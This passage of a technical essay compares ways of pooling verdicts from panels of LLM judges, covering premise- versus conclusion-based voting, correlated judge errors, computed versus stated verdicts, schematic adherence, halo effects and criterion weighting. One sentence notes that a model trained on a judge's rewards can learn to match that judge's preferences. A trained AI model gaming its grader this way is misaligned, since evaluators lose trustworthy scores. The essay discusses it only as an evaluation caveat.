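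Panel size alone can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are two criteria, each with a 50% chance of being met, so a quarter of outputs are sound, and judges are 70% accurate. With three judges, the conclusion-based procedure is right 80.9% of the time and the premise-based one 80.7%. With five, the premise-based procedure leads by 85.0% to 83.6%. With 101, it is almost always right, while the conclusion-based one is right only about 86% of the time because it still rejects most sound outputs. The judges' 70% accuracy is just below the 71% threshold that List found for two criteria, above which both procedures approach 100% accuracy as the panel grows.

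### What a conflict says about the output

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the procedures with ROC analysis, which plots the share of sound outputs that a procedure passes against the share of faulty outputs that it passes. They measure the faulty share on the hardest case, an output that meets exactly one of two criteria, and score each procedure by the gap between the two shares.

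They prove that the premise-based procedure always has the larger gap, for any odd panel of three or more judges and any accuracy between 0.5 and 1. This is consistent with Bovens and Rabinowicz, because weighing the two shares equally amounts to assuming that half of all outputs are sound, and the conclusion-based procedure has its advantage when sound outputs are rarer than that.

A panel of three judges shows why the theorem holds. The procedures conflict only if one judge accepts both criteria, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. That makes four "met" verdicts and two "not met" verdicts. If the output is sound, four of the six verdicts are right. If it fails one criterion, only three are right. This pattern is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely for a sound output as for one that fails a single criterion. The ratio is 2.3 at 70% accuracy and 9 at 90%. A conflict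 is therefore evidence that the output is sound, and the premise-based procedure passes the output in that case.

An evaluator can still prefer to reject such an output if false passes do enough harm. With three judges, the conclusion-based procedure is better when the weight on false passes, divided by the weight on false rejections, is greater than that same ratio. The weights must reflect both how harmful each error is and how common faulty outputs are.

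Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise for larger panels, called path-by-path. An output passes if the judges who accept both criteria outnumber those who reject the first, and also those who reject the second. With three or five judges, this gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based procedure, but with seven or more it falls between the two. The table shows their results for eleven judges who are each 75% accurate. The last column converts their weights into ratios.

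| Procedure | Sound outputs passed | Outputs with one failure passed | Best when a false pass weighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 93.3% | 3.3% | up to 7 times as much as a false rejection |
| Path-by-path | 77.8% | 1.1% | 7 to 55 times as much |
| Conclusion-based | 66.5% | 0.8% | over 55 times as much |

At 60% accuracy, the switching points fall to about 2 and 5, so the evaluator needs to estimate the judges' accuracy before choosing a pooling order. Improving that accuracy usually helps more than adding judges. To pass 95% of sound outputs under the premise-based procedure, a panel needs 23 judges who are 70% accurate, nine who are 80% accurate, or five who are 90% accurate.

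### Right for the right reasons

A panel can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose the warfarin answer is factually correct but lacks the warning. A judge who sees a factual error that isn't there and thinks the warning is adequate will correctly fail the answer, despite being wrong on both criteria.

Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the conclusion-based procedure owes its advantage to cases like this. They prove that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good if the aim is to be right for the right reasons. When most judges are right about both criteria, most are also right about each one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a different majority can be right about each criterion.

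In the five-judge example, the premise-based panel is right about both criteria 70% of the time, regardless of which criteria the answer meets. The chance that most of the judges are each right about both is only 48%. When an answer fails one criterion, the conclusion-based panel gives the right verdict 93% of the time, but in almost half of those correct verdicts, most of its judges have misjudged at least one criterion.

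Whether the reason for a verdict matters depends on how the verdict is used. If a release decision only needs to stop faulty outputs, a rejection for the wrong reason still stops them. But a developer who has to repair the output needs the right reason, because otherwise they might rewrite the facts and leave out the warning again.

### Reasons a panel can defend

Pettit, who proved the impossibility theorem with List, has a different argument for pooling by criterion. As Bovens and Rabinowicz present it, people should be able to contest a public decision by questioning the reasons behind it. They can do this when a group votes on the premises, because each reason then has the group's approval and anyone can challenge it. A vote on the conclusion alone doesn't reveal the reasons.

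The argument applies well to grading. If a panel fails an output because most judges found that a required warning was missing, the developer can point to the warning if the judges missed it. Voting on each criterion also makes it harder for a judge to fail an output over a concern that isn't in the rubric.

Bovens and Rabinowicz answer the demand for reasons with an argument they credit to Peter Pagin. That demand rests partly on the idea that a group should have knowledge, not just true opinions. But on one prominent view, reliabilism, knowledge is true belief from a reliable method. Where the conclusion-based procedure is more reliable, it would then also be the better source of knowledge, even if the panel can't agree on an explanation.

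The disagreement is about what the panel owes the people its verdict affects. A developer with a right of appeal has a strong claim to know the panel's reasons, but a user who might be harmed has a stronger interest in fewer false passes.

The panel's reasons also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the question. As with the grouped safety questions in DICES, a criterion can have a majority even when none of its parts does. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the conclusion-based procedure avoids this problem, because each judge's overall verdict is the same however the question is divided.

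### Judges who vote strategically

The calculations so far assume that judges report what they believe. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a judge who knows how the votes will be pooled may have a reason to misreport. In the original warfarin panel, Judges 3, 4 and 5 could make the answer fail under the premise-based procedure by all marking the warning "not met". They would not need to misreport under the conclusion-based procedure, because they could vote "fail". De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, cite a 2007 analysis by Dietrich and List in which a judge who wants the result to match their own opinion never does worse by voting honestly on the outcome.

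De Clippel and Eliaz instead study judges who all want the correct verdict. Even then, voting honestly isn't always the best strategy, because a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose one of five judges in the earlier example sees a fault and is about to vote "fail" on the output as a whole. Her vote decides the result only if the other four are split two to two. Such a split is 2.3 times as likely for a sound output as for one that fails a single criterion, so she may have good reason to doubt what she saw and vote "pass".

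For judges like this, de Clippel and Eliaz prove that premise-based voting can reproduce any symmetric equilibrium of conclusion-based voting. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no judge can do better by changing only their own, and it is symmetric if all judges use the same strategy. In the proof for the all-must-pass rule, judges who would have voted "pass" mark every criterion "met", and judges who would have voted "fail" mark every criterion "not met". Each criterion then gets as many "met" votes as the overall verdict would have received "pass" votes. The best result of premise-based voting is therefore at least as good as the best result of conclusion-based voting. This holds for any decision rule and for any supermajority requirement short of unanimity.

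Voting on the conditions can also be strictly better than voting on the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, three judges decide whether at least two of three conditions hold. Honest voting on the conditions gives the wrong decision 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best possible strategy for voting on the outcome. These error rates are converted from the paper's measure of welfare.

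The advantage almost always becomes marginal in large groups, because judges who vote strategically can correct for the strictness of conclusion-based voting. Honest judges can't, so 101 of them with 70% accuracy still reject most sound outputs. An LLM judge that grades each output separately usually has no information about how its verdict will be pooled, so the results for honest judges are probably the better guide to LLM panels.

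Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters look for procedures under which honest voting is also the best strategy. De Clippel and Eliaz summarise a 2011 draft in which Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters study rules that set a separate quota of votes for each of two premises. The draft gives the exact conditions under which some pair of quotas makes honest voting efficient, and when such a pair exists, it is unique. De Clippel and Eliaz object that whoever sets the quotas must know the voting model's parameters precisely and adjust the quotas whenever circumstances change. An evaluator would face the same difficulty when moving to a new AI model or a new kind of question.

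### When judges make the same mistakes

These results assume that judges err independently, which is their weakest part when applied to LLM panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

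Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to err on the same items. The average correlation φ was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)φ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five judges already gave 1.96 effective votes, so the last four added very little. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

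Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if its judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. He repeated the test on two other sets of language problems and on RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses.

| Test | Panel's accuracy | Predicted with independent errors | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
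| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

Using models from different companies didn't get rid of the correlation. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the correlation stronger. All but one of the more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The exception, an unstable method, recovered about 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

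These were classification tasks with one verdict per item, so the correlation could differ on rubric criteria. The most common human label is not always right on an ambiguous item, but the nine judges still gave only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best single judge is less useful in practice, because an evaluator needs correct labels to find out which judge is best.

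Difficult cases are an obvious source of shared errors. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz et al., 2026) had LLMs judge how plausible various events were. Two of the judges, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-30B, agreed 81.5% of the time on whether a set of sentences deserved the top grade. Yet on implausible events close to the borderline, the best judge was only 57% accurate, and people also disagreed most about those events. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right about hard cases. But in Kohli's main test, difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction.

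To see how shared errors affect the two procedures, we can extend the earlier example of five judges, two criteria and 70% accuracy. We assume that, on each criterion, there is a 40% chance that all the judges share one verdict, which is right 70% of the time, and a 60% chance that they judge independently. The correlation between any two judges is then 0.4, close to what Kohli measured.

| Judges' errors | Sound outputs passed: premise-based | Sound outputs passed: conclusion-based | One-failure outputs passed: premise-based | One-failure outputs passed: conclusion-based |
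|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 48% | 14% | 7% |
| 40% shared | 61% | 53% | 17% | 14% |
| Fully shared | 49% | 49% | 21% | 21% |

When errors are shared, the premise-based procedure accepts fewer sound outputs and the conclusion-based procedure accepts more faulty ones, so each loses its main advantage. When the errors are fully shared, the pooling order makes no difference.

In this model, the procedures can conflict only when the judges are independent on both criteria, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Both gaps between the procedures therefore shrink to 36% of their original size, and their ratio stays the same. When half of the outputs are sound, the conclusion-based procedure still rejects about three extra sound outputs for each extra faulty one it stops. Shared errors of this kind make the choice of procedure less important but don't change which one is better.

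Judges can also share an error on one criterion. If they all overlook the same weak warning, the majority on that criterion will be wrong however many judges there are. The conclusion-based procedure might still lead to rejection because judges object to other things, but that isn't reliable. Adding a judge with different weaknesses, such as a pharmacist who checks only the warning, would help more than adding another LLM that overlooks it too.

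### When there is no fact to get right

All of these results require each criterion to have a true answer. There is a fact about whether the warfarin answer names a safe painkiller, but there may be none about whether its tone is respectful, because two careful judges can agree on everything the answer contains and still hold different standards of respect. In that case, an accuracy figure such as 70% doesn't apply to either judge, and adding judges doesn't bring the panel closer to a true answer.

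Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some decisions the right result is whatever a legitimate procedure produces, but they add that people often draw this conclusion too quickly. People who lose a vote can accept that it was fair and still argue that the group chose badly given its own goals. Similarly, judges who disagree about respect may share the goal of not humiliating the user, and evidence about how users react could show that one of them is mistaken.

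When panel members disagree about values, the evaluator has to decide whose standards count and on which question. If the aim is to find out whether most people would consider a conversation unacceptable, the conclusion-based procedure measures that directly. The majority may have different reasons for finding it unacceptable, without any of them being wrong. If an organisation has adopted specific standards and wants the panel to judge whether an output violates each one, pooling by criterion makes more sense, because the organisation has already decided which reasons count.

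Many rubrics contain both factual criteria and matters of taste. In the warfarin rubric, correctness and the warning are mostly matters of fact, while suitability for the reader depends partly on taste. An evaluator can use the accuracy results to choose a procedure for the factual criteria, but not to decide how many votes a matter of taste should need.

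## Computing the overall verdict or asking the judge for it

The comparison of pooling orders relied on the assumption that each judge's overall verdict follows from that judge's own criterion verdicts. A judge asked for an overall verdict directly may give one that doesn't follow from them, which can't happen when the verdict is computed from them.

### Judges who depart from their own criterion verdicts

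In the contract case, a judge who finds a contract but no breach has to vote "not liable", but an LLM that gives a score out of ten doesn't have to follow its criterion scores in this way. It may give a high score despite a failed criterion, weigh the criteria in its own way, or base the score partly on something the rubric doesn't mention.

Suppose the five judges of the warfarin answer also give stated verdicts, and the written rule is all-must-pass.

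| | Criterion marked "not met" | Computed verdict | Stated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | none | pass | pass |
| Judge 2 | none | pass | fail |
| Judge 3 | factual correctness | fail | pass |
| Judge 4 | the warning | fail | fail |
| Judge 5 | suits the reader | fail | pass |
| Majority | none | fail | pass |

Judge 2 noticed that the man's pain began after a fall and thinks the answer should have told him to see a doctor. Judges 3 and 5 consider their objections too small to fail the answer. The answer fails by three to two on the computed verdicts and passes by three to two on the stated verdicts.

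Comparing only the majority on each criterion with the majority of the stated verdicts would show no conflict here, although three of the five judges departed from the rule. Stated verdicts can also create conflicts that can't occur when every judge follows the rule. If three judges mark the warning "not met" and pass the answer anyway, the panel passes an answer that most of its members say lacks the warning. The limits based on vote totals and the accuracy calculations for the two pooling orders therefore don't apply to stated verdicts.

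To separate the two problems, an evaluator can ask each judge for a verdict and also compute one from that judge's criterion scores. If the two verdicts differ, the judge departed from the rule. The doctrinal paradox occurs when, using only computed verdicts, pooling the judges' criterion scores and then applying the rule gives a different result from applying the rule to each judge's scores and then pooling the verdicts.

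Two sets of experiments have compared the written rule with the judge's own total. Which one is better depends on the rubric, the judge and the task.

### Computed and stated verdicts as training rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of verdict to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They had about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science. Stronger LLMs wrote a rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. During training, the small model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini's grades served as the rewards.

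In the explicit version, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion separately, and a weighted sum combined the results into a reward. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, GPT-4o-mini read the answer together with the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

The implicit version had the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are over a model trained on ratings that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric, so they don't measure the advantage of a stated verdict over a computed one.

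A weighted sum could go wrong on one of the paper's rubrics, which is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the total weight is 5.3. An answer that meets everything except the essential criterion on the safe dose scores 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = 0.81. Yet under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that lacks an essential element is invalid. A judge who gives a single rating can rate the answer 2 out of 10 because the criterion it misses is labeled "essential".

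It isn't clear that GPT-4o-mini used the labels this way. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with unlabelled rubrics scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the labels. The explicit and implicit versions also differ in several ways. The explicit judge sees one criterion at a time, while the implicit judge sees them all, and the researchers set the weights in the explicit version. A cleaner test would have the same judge give the criterion verdicts and the total in one reading, then train one model on the verdicts and another on the total.

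GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers after training, so a model that had learned to match this particular judge's preferences, as one did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, would have had an advantage. This is less of a concern for the GPQA-Diamond results because the questions have fixed answers. The HealthBench results also count in favour of the implicit version, because training on stated verdicts worked well even though HealthBench computes its verdicts by adding up points for separate criteria.

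The same paper shows that giving a judge a rubric can help even when the verdict isn't computed from it. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had an LLM write a worse version of each. Judges of every size preferred the better answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. A model trained with the small Qwen-7B-Instruct as judge scored 26.7% when the judge had the rubric and 22.0% when it didn't. With the larger Qwen-14B-Instruct as judge, the scores were almost equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

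### RAND's comparison with expert scores

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, measured how close LLM judges come to expert scores. In the single-rubric method, the judge reads the whole rubric and states one score. Two other methods compute the score:

- In criteria decomposition, an LLM rewrites the rubric as a set of criteria and subcriteria. The judge scores these, and a weighted sum combines them.
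- In the list-of-items method, the judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each required item, and the score is the number of items present.

The error measure is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, scaled so that benchmarks with different scoring ranges can be compared. The researchers tested decomposition on HarmBench, which checks whether models comply with harmful requests, and on PERSUADE, a collection of school essays.

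| Judge | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, decomposed | PERSUADE, single rubric | PERSUADE, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.136 | 0.180 |

The judge's stated score was closer to the experts' scores in all ten comparisons. On HarmBench's scale of 0 to 3, GPT-4.1 was off by about 0.3 points with a single rubric and 0.7 points with decomposed criteria. On the essays, the two methods had nearly equal error only with GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's error rose from 0.119 with a single rubric to 0.155 with decomposed criteria.

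The researchers tested lists of items on two biology benchmarks. BioTAQ has 48 written answers, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

| Judge | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
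| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On BioTAQ, lists helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. However, most of the differences on BioTAQ are well within the margin of error. The only large difference is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and even there the 95% confidence intervals just touch. On TwistDNA, the single rubric did better with every judge.

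These results favour stated verdicts, but the HarmBench gap probably overstates how much worse computed verdicts are, because decomposition changed the rubric's wording as well as how the overall score was reached. Another method in the study, metaprompting, had an LLM rewrite the rubric but still asked the judge for one overall score. Its errors on HarmBench ranged from 0.436 to 0.524, higher than decomposition's with every judge. Rewriting a rubric can therefore increase error substantially even when the judge gives the overall score directly.

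The weights are another weak point. Dev and colleagues fitted them to 85 synthetic answers, which may differ from the real ones, and they suspect that the method fitted the synthetic data too closely. Fitting the weights to real overall labels might have worked better.

The comparison also depends on which human scores the judge is meant to match. On HarmBench, three people each gave a response a 0 or a 1, and the researchers added up the three votes. On PERSUADE, experts gave each essay a single grade under a holistic rubric. In both cases, the judge was trying to match people's overall impressions, which a stated verdict resembles. Another difference is that a sum of nine subcriteria reaches the bottom of the scale only if all nine score zero. If a model refuses a harmful request and the judge wrongly credits one of nine equally weighted subcriteria, the error is 0.11, while a judge that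 states an overall score can give zero.

All five judges were also fairly old by the standards of 2026, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. RAND recommends the single-rubric method as the default, with lists of items as an option for small models or long lists. This is sensible advice for predicting an expert's overall grade, but it is less relevant to an organisation that wants to know whether an output broke any of its written rules, because the organisation isn't trying to match an expert's overall impression.

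*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade one criterion at a time. Its design also includes a whole-rubric mode, in which a judge reads all the criteria at once but still returns a verdict on each. The other experiments showed the judge the whole rubric and also let it state the total, whereas this mode makes only the first change.

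### When separate criteria help

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rubric by level of detail. A holistic rubric leads to one overall judgement, an analytic rubric has a separate score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements that are as small as possible. The main argument for atomic rubrics is consistency. CheckEval, a method that replaces ratings with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, raised agreement between LLM judges.

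Agreement between judges is valuable because a score that depends on the choice of judge is hard to interpret. But judges can agree on a wrong answer, as Kohli's panel did on 51 items, and they can also agree on yes-or-no questions by chance. Two judges who each mark 90% of criteria "met" at random will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If two real judges also mark 90% of criteria "met" and agree 90% of the time, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend yes-or-no items and chance-corrected agreement figures for medical rubrics.

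A better-written rubric can also raise agreement between raters without having more parts. Jiang and colleagues describe IDEA, a four-part instrument for assessing how medical trainees document their reasoning. In the original studies, agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A revised version kept the four parts and reached 0.84. The figures come from different studies, so the revision may not account for all of the improvement.

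Chen and colleagues cite evidence that checklists beat scalar reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single number. That evidence supports using explicit criteria, but it doesn't compare computing a total from the criterion scores with asking a judge who sees the same criteria to state one.

Zhang (2026) compared holistic and atomic judging and found that the right level of detail also depends on the task. Atomic criteria suit instructions and facts that a judge can check one by one, such as whether the warfarin answer mentions ibuprofen. Holistic judging works better when completeness matters. An evaluator can combine the two by adding a criterion for whether the answer as a whole leaves out anything important, and still compute the verdict from the criterion scores.

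### Schematic adherence

If an evaluator asks the judge to state an overall verdict, schematic adherence measures how closely that verdict follows the criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues calculated it for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Their judges compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

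The calculation treats the overall verdict as something to predict from the criterion scores. Let *o*ᵢ be the overall verdict on comparison *i*, and *f*ᵢⱼ the score on criterion *j*. The simpler of the two regressions is:

*o*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*f*ᵢ₁ + … + βₖ*f*ᵢₖ + εᵢ

The β values are the weights that best fit the judge's verdicts, and εᵢ is what remains unexplained. The other regression adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair of scores. For either one, the share of variance explained is:

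*R*² = 1 − Σ(*o*ᵢ − *ô*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ(*o*ᵢ − *ō*)²

Here *ô*ᵢ is the predicted verdict and *ō* the average verdict. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two *R*² values.

| Judge | Criterion scores only | With squares and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
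| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

Both models that could reason before answering had higher values when they did so. This gives some reason to expect higher values from later reasoning models, but two models are weak evidence.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall scores, even though much of the variation in individual verdicts was unexplained. They argue that the ranking hides the judges' inconsistency. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to rank models, if the verdicts' departures from the criterion scores cancel out across questions. But that cancelling doesn't help someone who relies on a single verdict, for instance to block an unsafe answer.

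### What a low value can mean

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, by Feuer and two other researchers, treats the unexplained part as a sign of bias. The paper defines bias as systematic deviation caused by factors the rubric doesn't capture, and measures it as √(1 − *R*²). This gives 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and up to 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. It proposes compressing the judge's scores and adding random noise, so that readers don't mistake differences that may come from bias for real ones.

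By this definition, Judge 2 is biased because its stated verdict takes into account the man's fall, which is outside the rubric. But noticing the fall makes the verdict better. Adding noise to the verdict would hide useful information, while adding a criterion about injuries would fix the problem. The paper partly accepts this reading, since it attributes low adherence mainly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design and less to the particular judge.

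A low adherence score can also come from a judge that followed its instructions exactly. Feuer and colleagues told their judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of question at hand. A judge might reasonably give safety the most weight on a medical question and style the most weight on a poem. A regression with the same weights for every question can't reproduce such verdicts. The researchers also fit separate weights to groups of similar questions to see how stable the weights are, but the main adherence score uses one set of weights for all questions.

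The decision rule matters as well. Suppose a judge follows an all-must-pass rule perfectly on five yes-or-no criteria, and whether an output meets one criterion is independent of whether it meets the others. The value then depends on how often outputs meet the criteria:

| Share of outputs that meet each criterion | *R*², criterion scores only | *R*², with squares and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
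| 90% | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The judge is equally faithful in both rows, so low adherence can reflect the outputs in the sample rather than the judge. Comparing two judges is therefore fair only if they graded the same outputs.

A high *R*² doesn't prove that the judge used the evaluator's rule either, because the regression chooses the weights that fit best. A judge that ignores everything except style has an *R*² of 1. An evaluator who has already written a decision rule can check more directly by applying it to the judge's criterion verdicts and counting how often the result differs from the judge's overall verdict.

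To find out whether differences come from bias or from the rubric, an evaluator can first rerun the judge on the same outputs. If the stated verdict changes while the criterion verdicts stay the same, at least part of the difference is random. The evaluator can then read the outputs with the largest persistent differences and look for a pattern. If the judge fails answers that ignore an injury, the rubric probably needs a new criterion. If the judge passes answers because they are long or neatly formatted, and nobody thinks those qualities should count, the judge is biased. Adding the suspected factor to the regression will raise *R*² in both cases, so a person still has to decide whether the factor should matter.

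### Halo effects

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* grades one criterion at a time for its main results, partly to avoid halo effects. It cites Thorndike's 1920 work on the same effect in human ratings.

A halo effect can also make schematic adherence misleading. Suppose a judge likes the warfarin answer, decides that it deserves 4 out of 5, and then gives it a 4 on correctness, the warning and suitability. If the judge grades every answer this way, the criterion scores predict the overall verdict perfectly and *R*² is 1, but the scores carry no more information than the first impression. Computing the verdict doesn't help, because any weighted average of three 4s is 4. The computed and stated verdicts will agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that either is correct.

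Feuer and colleagues found signs of this. Although they told the judges not to mix the criteria, the rank correlation, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. They conclude that the judges could hardly tell the criteria apart. Some correlation is expected, though, because a strong model tends to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better written than a weak model's. A correlation of 0.93 seems too high for criteria as different as safety and conciseness, but we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of it comes from the judge.

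In the same study, asking about each criterion separately changed the scores considerably, but the order of the models stayed the same. A halo effect would produce this result, but LLM judges can also give different scores just because the prompt is different.

A more direct test is to change only one feature of an answer. If an evaluator deletes the ibuprofen warning from the warfarin answer, the score for the warning should fall, and the score for suitable language should stay about the same. If the language score falls too, the judge is probably grading from a general impression. The evaluator can also improve only the layout and see whether the score for factual correctness rises.

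The order of the questions can matter too, because what an LLM has already written influences what it writes next. A judge that gives the overall verdict first may then choose criterion verdicts that justify it, while one that starts with the criteria may choose an overall verdict that matches them. An evaluator who wants two independent readings can ask for the overall verdict in a separate request that doesn't include the judge's criterion verdicts.

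When an organisation has written rules that it must be able to explain, it can make the computed verdict official and use the judge's stated verdict to flag answers for review. If an answer passes every criterion but the judge still calls it unsafe, a person reads it and decides whether the judge was wrong or the rubric left something out. When the aim is to predict how experts would grade an answer overall, RAND's results support making the stated verdict official, after checking it against real expert grades.

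## Setting and learning the weights of criteria

A judge who gives an overall verdict weighs the criteria without stating their weights, but an evaluator who computes the verdict as a weighted sum has to choose them. The weights determine how much a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

### What a weight means

Weights determine how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. Suppose the warfarin rubric scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and gives the warning a weight of 0.5, with 0.25 each for factual correctness and suitability. A fall of 0.1 in the warning's score then lowers the overall score as much as a fall of 0.2 in suitability. In general, offsetting a loss of *d* on criterion *i* requires a gain of *d* × *w*ᵢ ÷ *w*ⱼ on criterion *j*.

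Asking experts how important each criterion is doesn't establish how many points on one criterion make up for a point on another. A doctor who rates the warning 5 out of 5 and suitability 4 hasn't agreed that a little more than one point of suitability makes up for one point of warning, because nobody asked her about that trade. The question also doesn't specify what the lowest and highest scores on each criterion mean. She will call factual correctness very important whether any small slip loses the point or only a dangerous error does, but the point is worth less in the first case.

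A better method is to describe an answer that lacks both a warning and suitable language, then ask her which fault she would fix first and how much more that fix is worth than the other. Decision analysts call this swing weighting. If she says four times as much, the weights should be 4 to 1. If she says that no improvement in language could make up for the missing warning, no weight can express her view, and the warning should be a gate.

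### Expert points, labels and equal weights

The most direct method is to have experts assign points, as the physicians behind HealthBench did. An evaluator can check the points by showing the experts the resulting trade-offs. In the haemophilia rubric, mentioning fluids and giving specific dosing earn 15 points together, while immediately telling the clinician to call for help earns 10. A physician seeing this comparison may want to change the points.

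Experts can agree more easily on labels such as "essential" and "optional", but someone still has to turn the labels into numbers. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones, so four optional criteria together outweigh one essential criterion.

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) have an LLM rate each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, then divide each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get its weight. On a ten-criterion warfarin rubric, a warning rated 5 among nine criteria rated 3 would get 5 ÷ 32, or 16% of the weight. At a cut-off of 0.7, the warning would need 30% of the weight for its omission to fail an otherwise perfect answer. Because 5 is the highest possible rating, the warning could reach 30% only if the other nine ratings averaged below 1.3.

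Equal weights avoid these judgements, but they aren't neutral, because a part of the question counts for more when the author splits it into more criteria.

### Learning a shared mapping from peer reviews

An evaluator can infer a rule for combining criterion scores from people's overall verdicts instead of asking them for weights. Academic peer review provides suitable data because reviewers often score a paper on several criteria and then recommend acceptance or rejection. But different reviewers combine the same scores differently. This problem is usually called *commensuration bias*, and *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) treats it as a source of arbitrariness in conference decisions.

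Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, describe how the organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, wrote a rule for combining scores because they wanted "exciting but imperfect" papers to beat safe ones. They told reviewers to score eight criteria from 1 to 6 and to strongly accept any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. Under this rule, a dull paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else also qualified for strong acceptance. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

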